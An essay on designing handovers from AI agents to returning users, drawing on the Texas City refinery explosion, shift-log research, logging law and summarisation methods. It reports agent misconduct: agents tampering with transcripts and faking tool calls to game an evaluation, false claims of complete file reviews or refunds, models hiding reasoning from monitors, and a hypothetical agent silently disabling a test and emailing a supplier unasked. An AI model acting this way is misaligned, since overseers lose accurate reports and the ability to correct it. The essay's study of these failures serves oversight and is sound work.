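An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute. Operators were restarting a section of the refinery that included a 52-metre tower for processing raffinate, a flammable liquid.

During the night, the lead operator filled the tower from a small control room close to the equipment. The liquid level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. An alarm went off at 3:09, when the reading reached 72%, and stayed on until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78% but didn't, and nobody noticed. The lead operator stopped filling at a reading of 99%, shut off the pumps and left the tower's outflow control valve closed. The written procedure assumed one continuous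 startup and gave no instructions for stopping halfway. The lead operator did not use it or record which steps were complete.

The lead operator went home shortly before 5:00, about an hour before the shift ended, after briefly describing the work to a supervisor and to the night board operator, who was running two other units from the central control room. The log entry read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." ISOM is the unit, and "pack" means to fill equipment. Elsewhere the CSB gives the entry as "Packed raff with raff." Neither version includes the amount of liquid, the equipment that contained it or the point where the startup had stopped.

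By the time the day board operator arrived at 6:06, the person who could have explained the entry had left. The night board operator stayed until 6:23 but had not filled the tower and could add little. The day board operator concluded that only the tower contained liquid, but the heat exchangers and piping were full too. An experienced supervisor arrived at 7:15, more than an hour late, and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Shift directors had agreed that morning not to start the section because they believed the storage tanks were full, but no one told the crew. The operators also misunderstood each other about which product they could send to storage, so the day board operator kept the outlet valve closed.

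At 9:51 the crew resumed the startup, and more raffinate flowed into the tower. The level reading was 97%, which the day operator considered normal. Over the next three hours the reading fell while the tower filled.

| Time | Instrument reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
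| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 13:14 liquid began to flow out of the top of the tower, and six minutes later the vapour exploded.

A better log entry might not have prevented this. The night operator could have written down which equipment was full, which steps were complete and that an alarm was on, but not the true level, which the instrument could not show. Crews also routinely overfilled the tower, taking the level above the instrument's range in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000. The day operator had a clue on the control board, which showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and only 4,100 leaving, but the procedure did not include comparing the two flows. The CSB treats the poor handover as one of several causes, which also include the faulty instrument and a procedure that no longer matched how people worked.

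A field for alarms and other safeguards might have been more useful than a fuller account of the filling. Someone would have had to write that one high-level alarm was on and the other was not, and might then have asked why. This is uncertain, though, because the operators did not know the level at which the second alarm was supposed to sound.

Texas City also had forms that should have caught some of these problems. A supervisor initialled the startup procedure to confirm that technicians had checked the alarms, although they had not tested most of them. On a supervisor's instructions, a trainee initialled the steps requiring adequate staffing and the correction of unsafe conditions. Anyone reading the procedure later would have seen these checks marked as complete.

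The startup was a particularly bad time for a weak handover. Amoco, which merged with BP in the late 1990s, had analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation. CSB's *Safety Digest* cites an industry estimate of five times. Neither figure measures how much of the danger comes from changing shifts.

### What a structured log improves

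The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group led by Honeywell, has tried to measure the benefit of structured shift handovers. JPT's *Abnormal-Situation Management in Offshore Operations* (2013) describes the consortium's analysis of 32 incident reports, which led to case studies on shift handover, alarm floods and overview displays. For the handover experiment, Plocher and colleagues recruited ten pairs of experienced operators at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa.

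One operator in each pair dealt with a simulated power cut or burst steam pipe and shut down the unit. That operator then wrote a log and briefed the other, who had to restart it. The pair later swapped roles and worked through the other emergency. They used the refinery's usual log for the first handover and a log with a built-in checklist for the second. The researchers compared each log with a model log by refinery experts. Right after the handover, they also tested how much the incoming operator remembered, and during the restart they asked questions about the earlier events.

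| Measure | Usual log | Log with checklist | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected items in the log | 57.5% | 76.1% | below 0.02 |
| Items recalled after the handover | 42.1% | 51.1% | 0.12 |
| Questions answered correctly during the restart | 48.6% | 56.4% | 0.11 |
| Length of the handover | 280 s | 324 s | 0.13 |

Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover* series cites this experiment when it states that 18% of the expected content is missing from typical logs. That figure circulates in the industry and appears to come from this experiment, where 18.6 percentage points was the difference between the two kinds of log. The usual log lacked about 42% of the expected items, and the log with the checklist still lacked about 24%, more than half as much. The 18% figure therefore understates how much was missing from the usual log, at least in this experiment.

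The researchers report that only the improvement in the logs themselves was statistically significant. They set a lenient threshold of 0.10 for the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of log had no effect. They describe the tests of recall and of the questions as one-tailed, meaning that only a difference in the predicted direction counts, but the p-values they print match two-tailed tests. The one-tailed values would be about 0.06, which would pass their threshold but not the usual 0.05.

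The order of the trials is a more serious problem. Every pair used the checklist second, so any benefit from practice would look like a benefit of the checklist. The researchers expected practice to matter little because the operators did handovers all the time, but the operators were not used to the simulated emergencies or the tests. The researchers also designed the emergencies to produce at least one item for every category in the checklist, which a real night shift would not do. On the other hand, the operators had a median of 20 years' experience and probably knew what to write down without help, so beginners might benefit more.

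Incoming operators remembered much less than the logs contained. With the checklist, the logs held 76% of the expected items, but operators recalled only 51% of the key items minutes after the briefing. The two lists of items may not have been identical, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The checklist raised the completeness of the logs by about 19 percentage points, but raised operators' recall by only about 9. Operators can look things up later in a more complete log, but they won't remember everything in it.

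Engen then introduced the structured log throughout the refinery. Thompson and Plocher (2011), in *Structured Approach to Shift Handover Improves Situation Awareness*, report that the introduction was generally successful, but that the new log was much longer than the old one and operators put too much under "Other". The refinery planned to create a separate, shorter report for handovers. A form long enough to prevent omissions can evidently become too long to use at handover, which is also the reason for machine-written summaries.

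*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes an earlier project to improve handovers across BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Yokogawa apparently refers to this project when it reports a "71% improvement" in the content of logs. The number comes from a survey of operators, so it more likely means that 71% of them thought the logs had improved. The CSB remarks that managers at BP's Texas City refinery did not appear to have learned from Grangemouth.

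The broadest recent overview is a 2019 review by Clark, Stanton and Revell of 83 papers on handover in energy, healthcare, aviation and other fields. *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* (Doyle, 2019) summarizes it. Two thirds of the papers discussed standard protocols such as checklists, and 12 of the 14 papers on energy production treated reading the logs as a top priority. These counts reflect what researchers recommend or study and don't measure how well it works. The reviewers also warn that standard forms can turn a handover into a one-way transmission, and that a rigid checklist can leave out important context. They suggest allowing extra time for people who have been away longer. Few agent interfaces could do this without first knowing how long the person had been away.

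### When the automation fails

An operator who takes over from failed automation gets almost none of this. The automation provides no briefing or explanation of what its actions were meant to achieve, and the operator may have little time to cross-check the plant. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, which isn't possible before an unexpected failure.

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin studied this situation with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants kept values such as oxygen and pressure within limits and dealt with faults. In an experiment published in 2012, some participants had no automated help and others had one of three aids. The first only diagnosed the fault, the second also recommended a repair, and the third also carried out the repair. All three aids improved performance while they were working.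 When participants had to manage without the aid again, the group whose aid had carried out repairs had problems. Participants did not always check the aid's diagnoses fully, whichever aid they had.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found the same trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. Both were most likely to worsen once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people lose track of a situation when a machine makes the decisions. AI agents are well past that level of automation, since they also carry out the actions they choose.

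It is less clear that the result applies to professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test for it. Professional crews have years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult, any of which could plausibly protect them from the worst effects. If so, the laboratory results may apply more to an inexperienced user of an agent than to an engineer who knows the code base well. However, as in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, none of the participants had been away.

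### Designing the handover from software to a person

Some people who work with software have begun to borrow handover practices from process control and other industries. *Passing the Baton* (2026) notes that little research exists on how teams that respond to cyberattacks around the clock change shifts, and adapts advice from other fields into a template that each team can adjust. The study is exploratory and aims to refine the guidelines with experts, so it can't yet show that teams using them miss less.

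The most useful thing to borrow is probably a short set of required fields. Applied to the hypothetical overnight run, in which an agent moved a billing service to a new database, the fields that Texas City lacked could look like this:

| Field | Texas City | Overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work stopped | Startup halted after filling, later steps not done | Two decisions open |
| What changed | Tower, heat exchangers and piping full of liquid | 37 files changed, one email sent to a supplier |
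| Safeguards off or not working | One high-level alarm on, the second silent | One failing test switched off |
| What the next person must settle | Which storage tanks can take the product | The two decisions, and whether the test is still needed |

An agent that has to fill in the third row must either mention the disabled test or falsely write "none". The initials on the paper form at Texas City showed only that someone had signed, but a program can compare the active tests before and after a run and fill in the field itself, without relying on the agent's account. This works only for safeguards the designer thought of in advance. Any others would be listed under "Other" or left out.

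The Piper Alpha disaster suggests that unfinished work should be listed by what it affects rather than by task. If one agent has been moving a database and another has been changing its access rights, a user who is about to switch the database on should see both jobs together. The interface could also keep the database off until someone has closed both jobs, which would protect a user who doesn't read the list.

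Two-way questioning carries over quite well to agents, which are in one respect easier to question than colleagues. The lead operator at Texas City had gone home before the day shift arrived, but a user can question an agent at any hour, provided it still has access to the record of the run. The user can also state an expectation, such as "so every invoice from March is in the new database", and have the agent check it against the data, which gives stronger evidence than a colleague's nod would.

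A colleague's judgement of what the other person does not know is harder to replace. An outgoing operator may remember that the incoming one was on holiday when the crew replaced a valve, or notice a puzzled look and explain an entry again. An agent may have no information about what its user has read, forgotten or heard from someone else since the run began. Human colleagues also make mistakes here. Yokogawa warns that operators leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and the night board operator at Texas City could not explain work that someone else had done. Questions cannot fully make up for an agent's lack of this judgement, because people ask only about things they suspect. The night shift on Piper Alpha knew that the pump had been out for maintenance and had no reason to ask about a valve.

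## Recording and summarising what the system did

A user can question an agent about a finished run, but the answers are worth little without a record to check them against. Few people will read the whole record, but it provides the material for a shorter summary and a way to check that summary when it seems doubtful.

### What each entry needs

Somebody who opens a single entry should be able to understand it without reading the entries around it. In the overnight run, the entry for the disabled test might look like this:

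| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:40 | The developer can't tell whether the last check of the invoices came before or after |
| Action | Switched off a test | "Edited a file" could mean almost anything |
| Target | Part-refund rounding test, billing service | The developer has to search for the test |
| Result | Test no longer runs, remaining tests pass | A failed attempt looks like a success |
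| Authority | General permission to edit code, no instruction about tests | The developer can't separate their own requests from the agent's ideas |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, by restoring one line | The developer doesn't know what to deal with first |

Ordinary logs usually cover the first four fields. Authority is easy to add if the software checks permissions before each action, because the check identifies the rule or user message that allowed it. It is harder to record whether someone can undo an action, because the answer changes with time. A deleted table may be recoverable until the last backup expires, so recording the expiry date is more useful than recording "yes".

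*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that builds such a record while a coding agent works. It copies the session's transcript unchanged, then sorts the contents into messages, tool calls, results and other types. It marks any line it can't interpret instead of dropping it, so the reader can tell a quiet stretch of the run from a gap in the record.

The agent should not be able to alter its own record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites METR's analysis of an incident in which agents that were meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. It is therefore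 safer for the tool that carries out an action to record it where the agent has no write access.

### Snapshots of the outside world

Even an accurate log covers only the channels that the logging software monitors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a viewer that lists the edits from each turn. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, this list includes only changes made with the agent's file-editing tool. Changes the agent made by running operating-system commands appear only in a separate view that compares the files themselves.

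A log can also contain an action that had no effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the airline's database contains neither change.

For both reasons, the system should take a snapshot of the outside world before and after the run. For the billing service, a snapshot could include the files, the number and total value of the invoices, the active tests, the access rights and the outgoing mail. Comparing the snapshots gives a list of changes that doesn't depend on what the agent reported. A program can match this list against the log. A change with no matching action needs an explanation, and so does an action that should have changed something but didn't.

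Snapshots have limits too. If the agent gives itself administrator rights at 02:00 and removes them at 02:10, the snapshots at 18:00 and 08:00 will be identical, and only the log will show the change. If a colleague worked in the same database that night, their changes will look like the agent's. A snapshot also contains only what someone decided to measure, as was true of the level instrument at Texas City.

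The opposite mistake is to conclude from a chat log that an agent skipped a task, when the tool calls and edits may have happened outside the chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, warns against this.

### Stated reasons

Many agents write down their reasoning as they work, and a returning user will naturally look there to find out why the agent did something. But this part of the record is becoming less complete. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

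An interface should still store the agent's stated reasons, but label them as the agent's statements and keep them separate from the actions and results. If the log contains no reason for switching off the test, the developer can ask the agent in the morning. However, the answer may be a plausible explanation composed at 08:05 rather than the actual reason the agent switched off the test at 03:40, and the developer couldn't tell which from the record.

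### Provenance graphs

A log lists events in time order, but neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and an action at 05:00 may depend on a file from 19:00. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes logs, which record what happened, from provenance graphs, which record what depended on what. A provenance graph links each result to the actions, sources and decisions it came from.

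Most such graphs build on PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three kinds of node: entities, such as files and data; activities, which use entities and generate new ones; and agents, the people or programs responsible for the activities. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It adds nodes for each tool use, each call to an AI model, the prompt, the response and the model's settings. A programmer adds a short marker to each tool's code, and the software records these nodes and their links during the run.

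Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layers, and an AI agent chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can spread through a part with thousands of layers. Someone who finds a flaw can follow the links backwards to the reading or response where it began, then forwards to every later layer it may have affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection from the sensors to the simulation was still under development. It demonstrated these searches but did not measure whether they help people find errors sooner.

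*PROV-AGENT* needs its markers in place before the run. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, rebuild the graph afterwards from an ordinary log. Their software collects identifying strings, such as filenames and web addresses, from the output of every action. It then draws a link from an output *e* to an action *a* if

K(*e*) ∩ refs(*a*) ≠ ∅, and *e* existed before *a*,

where K(*e*) is the set of strings that identify the output and refs(*a*) is the set of strings the action refers to. In plain terms, if one action produced "invoices_clean.csv" and a later one opened "invoices_clean.csv", the later action probably depended on the earlier.

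This rule misses dependencies that leave no shared name, such as when an agent reads a figure, rounds it and types it into a new script. The software therefore also looks for weaker evidence of a link, such as shared values and column names, and a language model reviews these possible links. Wu and colleagues keep the exact links distinguishable from the inferred ones so that users can tell which kind they are relying on. To test the method, they labelled 234 links in ten logs by hand, and they call the first results promising. They have not yet tested it on very long logs, where a returning user would most need help.

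*LEDGER* is closer to what that user wants, because it starts from claims. Its graph has links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports", so a user can trace the claim that all invoice totals match back to the comparison behind it. Fixed rules produce the bottom layer of the graph, but an AI model groups the entries and draws the links. Kim and colleagues point out that everything above the bottom layer is therefore an interpretation. A user can follow a "supports" link to the evidence but still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

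### What the law requires

Current logging law is mainly meant for investigating and supervising systems, and does little to help a person find out what a system did overnight. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

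The obligation will not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation extending these deadlines entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley. An agent that moves a billing database would probably not count as high-risk.

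*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs would fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. To address this, a log would also need to show who delegated what and whether anyone reviewed it.

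Rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Under the 2023 consolidated text, the car must record when the system switches on or off, when and why it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry must include the date, the time to within a second, and a reason where one applies. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash, and manufacturers must protect them from manipulation.

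An investigator can use these entries to establish whether the driver or the car was in control at a given moment. The entries do not describe the traffic the car detected, and the car has to keep routine lane changes only if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. A separate UN regulation for fully driverless vehicles also requires a data storage system (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates that regulation to 24 June 2026.

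### From a record to a summary

Summarising a run takes several steps, and most of the important ones come before anyone writes a sentence.

The software first groups actions into episodes. Forty entries in which the agent ran a test, read the error and edited a file become "repaired the invoice export". *LEDGER* sorts such groups by their role in the work, including planning, inspecting, executing and validating. Grouping saves the most words, but it can hide important details. If the disabled test is grouped under "fixed failing tests", no later step will recover it.

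Next the software works out the net changes. If the agent edited a file twelve times and then restored the original, there is no net change and the summary can leave the file out. Actions that reach other people don't cancel out. If the agent emailed a supplier the wrong date and then sent a correction, the supplier has still read both emails.

The software then scores each event by how consequential, surprising and hard to reverse it is. One measure of surprise, taken from information theory, gives an event with probability *p* a score of −log₂ *p* bits. If a quarter of all actions are file edits, an edit scores 2 bits, while something that happened once in 1,200 actions scores about 10. This measures only rarity, which can differ from what the user would find surprising. If an agent deletes a customer's data 300 times, each deletion gets a lower surprise score because deletions have become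 common.

Choices the agent made without flagging them are especially hard to score. Suh and colleagues describe a hypothetical research run with 46 experiments and 166 reports in which the agent narrowed six families of AI models to two and chose a scoring threshold that discarded partially correct answers. Each choice might take up one line of a log, but both affect every finding. A researcher who doesn't know about the threshold won't ask about it, so Suh and colleagues think that asking an agent for explanations solves only part of the problem.

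### Choosing what fits

At 15 words per entry, the log of the overnight run's 1,200 actions is 18,000 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take 75 minutes, and considerably longer if the developer stopped to think about each action. If the developer has five minutes, the summary can be up to 1,200 words long, a fifteenth of the log.

If item *i* has value *vᵢ* and length *lᵢ*, and the budget is *L* words, the task is to

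maximise Σ *vᵢxᵢ* subject to Σ *lᵢxᵢ* ≤ *L*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the summary includes the item and 0 if it doesn't. Computer scientists know this as the knapsack problem. To illustrate it, let the value be *c* × (1 + *s* + *r*), with consequence *c* from 0 to 10, and surprise *s* and irreversibility *r* from 0 to 1. Multiplying by *c* keeps strange but trivial events out. The scores below are invented.

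| Item | *c* | *s* | *r* | Value | Words | Value per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the supplier | 6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 17.4 | 90 | 19.3 |
| Disabled test | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 110 | 14.5 |
| Two open decisions | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 240 | 6.0 |
| Checks on the copied data | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Changes to 37 files, by purpose | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 320 | 2.6 |
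| Approaches the agent abandoned | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Changes to 37 files, one by one | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 1,100 | 0.8 |

The first five items take 960 words, or four minutes. The abandoned approaches don't fit in the remaining 240 words, but a shorter version would. The formula wrongly treats each item's value as independent of the others. Once the summary includes the changes by purpose, the file-by-file account of the same changes adds very little, so a real system has to reduce an item's value when another item already covers it.

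Short warnings tend to stay in the summary even when the software scores them wrongly. If it rated the disabled test's consequence at 2 instead of 8, the warning's value would fall to 4.0, but at 110 words it would still have more value per word than the file changes. The greater danger is that the software never lists an event as an item, so it seems sensible to always include some categories, whatever their score, like the required fields of a shift log. Ending the summary with the number of actions it leaves out would also help the reader judge how much they haven't seen.

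### Writing it and linking it to evidence

After selecting the items, the software writes the text and attaches each statement to the entries or snapshots that support it. The developer may read only the first few lines, so those matter most. A bad opening might be:

> I migrated the billing service to the new database. All active tests pass, and the code is cleaner and easier to maintain. I also coordinated with the supplier and noted a couple of follow-up items.

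Every sentence could be true. But "active" conceals the disabled test, "coordinated" conceals an email that nobody requested, and the follow-up items are decisions without which the job can't finish. A better opening would be:

> The billing service is not ready to go live. It runs on the new database, but I need you to decide whether to keep invoices older than seven years and when to shut down the old database. At 01:52 I emailed the supplier that invoices would come from a new address on Monday (entry 604). You had not asked for this, and I can't unsend it. At 03:40 I switched off one failing test, which checks part-refund rounding, without finding out why it failed (entry 811). I changed 37 files. The totals of all 52,300 invoices match (entry 1,140), but I did not compare the attachments.

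The last sentence shows the developer in six words where the checking stopped. Readers who doubt a statement can use the entry numbers to verify it in seconds, but a link doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the statement. Entry 1,140 might record a comparison of only a sample, so the software should check that the linked evidence covers the whole claim.

### Earlier methods

Researchers were working on such summaries before language models could write them. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) had mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University narrate the routes they had driven through its buildings. The robot could vary its account along three dimensions: abstraction, from map coordinates to named corridors and rooms; locality, the part of the route covered; and specificity, from a brief overview to a detailed narrative. It could therefore describe the same drive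 in one sentence for a visitor or in a long technical account for an engineer. The robot had an exact map and record of its route, so it didn't have to decide which of many dissimilar events mattered.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, 2018) addressed selection. It picks short clips that show a person how a game-playing program behaves. Such a program estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it expects if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

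*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the gap is small in an empty corridor and large when a wrong turn leads into a ghost. The method keeps the states with the largest gaps and the moments around them. A variant also avoids similar clips, which reduces the overlap that the knapsack formula doesn't account for. In Amir and Amir's experiments, people who saw these summaries were better at picking the stronger of two programs than people who saw simpler selections.

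The idea partly transfers to agents. Switching off a failing test matters more than choosing between two variable names because the options differ far more in their consequences. But a language-model agent doesn't normally have a table of expected rewards for every possible action, so another model would have to estimate the gap. The gap is also zero when every available action is equally bad, so the measure misses hopeless situations that a returning user would want to know about.

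*Aggregation by Provenance Types* (2015) summarised provenance graphs by grouping nodes that had the same chain of relations behind them, such as "derived from something attributed to a person", and counting the nodes in each group. A file with an unusual history then stood out as a group of one.

### How accurately agents report their own work

The agent that did the work usually writes the summary too. Smyth and colleagues tested how far a user can trust that summary. They gave twelve AI models five jobs reviewing sets of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They leniently counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

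In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent explicitly claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these cases, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about a fifth. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, through either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

So an explicit claim of completeness was almost worthless in these tasks. The agent falsely claimed completeness 409 times and opened every file in only 366 runs. Even if it claimed completeness in all 366 of those runs, only 47% of its claims would have been true.

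The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more (77%), but their users knew to keep looking.

The 47% figure doesn't apply to agents in general. The researchers designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. Newer models have come out since.

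Advani found a much lower rate of false claims in customer service. In 9,876 simulated conversations about flights, shopping and phone service, agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. Assuming they also said this in every successful conversation, about 7% of these statements were false. The two studies' rates differ mainly because the customer-service agents succeeded 82% of the time, whereas the reviewing agents usually left something out. How far a user can trust "done" therefore depends on how often agents finish that kind of task, as well as on how honest the agent is.

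In the phone-service conversations, false claims made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% for flights and 47% for shopping. The simulated customer in those conversations could check the phone's state independently. This suggests that independent checks reduce false reports, but it is only one setting, and Advani calls for more tests before drawing that conclusion. Advani also found that AI judges that read a transcript tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A summary by a second model is therefore a weak safeguard if that model sees only the first model's words.

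Agents also give inaccurate reports of their work in real sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, as cited by Smyth and colleagues, found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Because the figure is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions, we can't work out from it how often a given report is wrong.

Training may be part of the cause. If the people or programs that grade an agent during training see only its final message, a report that admits gaps can score lower than one that claims success. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI had earlier trained a model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, and that the company's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

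### Lost qualifications and favourable judgements

A summary can also go wrong by dropping the words that limit a claim, so that "the totals match in the sample I checked" becomes "the totals match". This is more likely when information is relayed several times, as when an agent delegates parts of a job to other agents and combines their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote a document in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, the agents opened more files. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, the agents still didn't disclose the gap.

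Agents also summarise their own history to save space in memory. *ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone-operating agent that combines its previous summary with the latest steps after every four actions. It aims to lose as little information as possible within a size limit, which resembles the knapsack problem above. Over 1,200 actions, it would rewrite the summary 300 times. If a qualification from the beginning had an independent 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only a 5% chance of reaching the end. A summary for a person should therefore come from the original record, not the agent's memory. Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) say in *AgentClick* that these automatic summaries often leave out things users need, and they built an interface in which the user can correct a summary before the agent saves it. They demonstrate the interface but have no user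 study.

Models may also judge their own work too kindly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Both weaknesses would make a summary worse, since writing one is mostly a matter of choosing the key findings. However, Epoch AI wasn't testing summaries for returning users, and events in a run, such as a disabled test or a sent email, may be easier to pick out than the main result of a research project.

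Hospitals have a comparable task when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model-Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman et al., 2024) compared machine-written handover notes with doctors' notes for 1,600 patients. The machine-written notes scored higher on automatic measures of detail and similarity to the patient's records. But emergency doctors who rated 50 of them gave the machine-written notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the doctors' notes. They found no critical safety risk in the machine-written notes. This suggests that a company that tunes its agent's summaries against automatic scores could improve the scores without making the summaries more useful.

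### Recaps in current products

The recaps that companies have built into their agents are mostly very short. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes one that Claude Code shows when the user returns to the terminal. Claude Code prepares it if the session has had at least three turns, the user has switched to another window, and at least three minutes have passed since the last completed turn. The recap is one line of up to 400 characters, roughly 65 words or 16 seconds of reading. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), the release notes that introduced it, recommends it for people who run several sessions at once. It can remind them which session was which, but it is too short to cover the five main items of the overnight run. It never appears automatically in non-interactive sessions, the kind that scripts start with nobody present.

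Qwen's *Session Recap Design* describes a similar feature in Qwen Code, a rival coding agent, which prepares its recap after the user has been away for five minutes. A fast model writes the recap without tools, so it can condense the conversation but can't open a file to check whether the conversation is accurate. In an optional Claude Code feature called "You should know", a second agent occasionally rereads the conversation and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the main agent chose without mentioning it. This comes closer to scoring events by surprise, but the second agent has no tools either.

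Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025) recaps the agent's work with counts, such as "32 tool calls, 3 files modified", and lets the user expand the details. If the software takes these counts from the log, the agent can't exaggerate them. But counts don't show how important each change is, so a disabled test would appear as just another modified file.

It might not even be visible in the list of files. Claude Code's panel of changes leaves out test files and generated files unless the user clicks the line showing how many there are. This is reasonable for someone who wants to see the main changes quickly, but in the overnight run it could hide the file that most needed attention.

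Replit, which makes an agent for building software, offers instructions for a different kind of briefing. After a user's holiday, the agent goes through their messages and calendar and lists what needs a decision or a reply. Replit advises users to open two of the listed threads and confirm that they need attention. If 2 of 20 listed threads didn't need attention, opening two at random would catch at least one of them about 19% of the time. This check can't find threads that the agent left out.

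## Picking out anomalies

An agent may leave a problem out of its briefing because it never noticed it. An interface can therefore run a separate detector over the record to flag possible anomalies. The detector's usefulness depends on what share of its alerts are real, which depends as much on how rare problems are as on how good the detector is.

### Three kinds of anomaly

An event can be statistically unusual, conflict with the task's requirements, or exceed the agent's permissions. It may be only one of these, as some possible events from the overnight run show.

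| Event | Unusual? | Contrary to the task? | Outside permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one very large table takes 50 minutes instead of two | Yes | No | No |
| A routine edit drops the tax number from new invoices | No | Yes | No |
| The agent reads staff salaries in a neighbouring database, as it does on every run | No | No | Yes |
| The agent switches off a failing test | Yes | Depends on what the test protected | No |
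| The agent never compares the invoice attachments | No entry to count | Yes | No |

A detector for rare events would flag the slow copy, which is harmless, and the disabled test, which might matter. It would miss the faulty invoices and the salary data.

The missing comparison is also an anomaly, although it left no entry to flag. So was the second alarm at Texas City, which failed to sound. A detector needs a list of what should have happened to detect a missing event.

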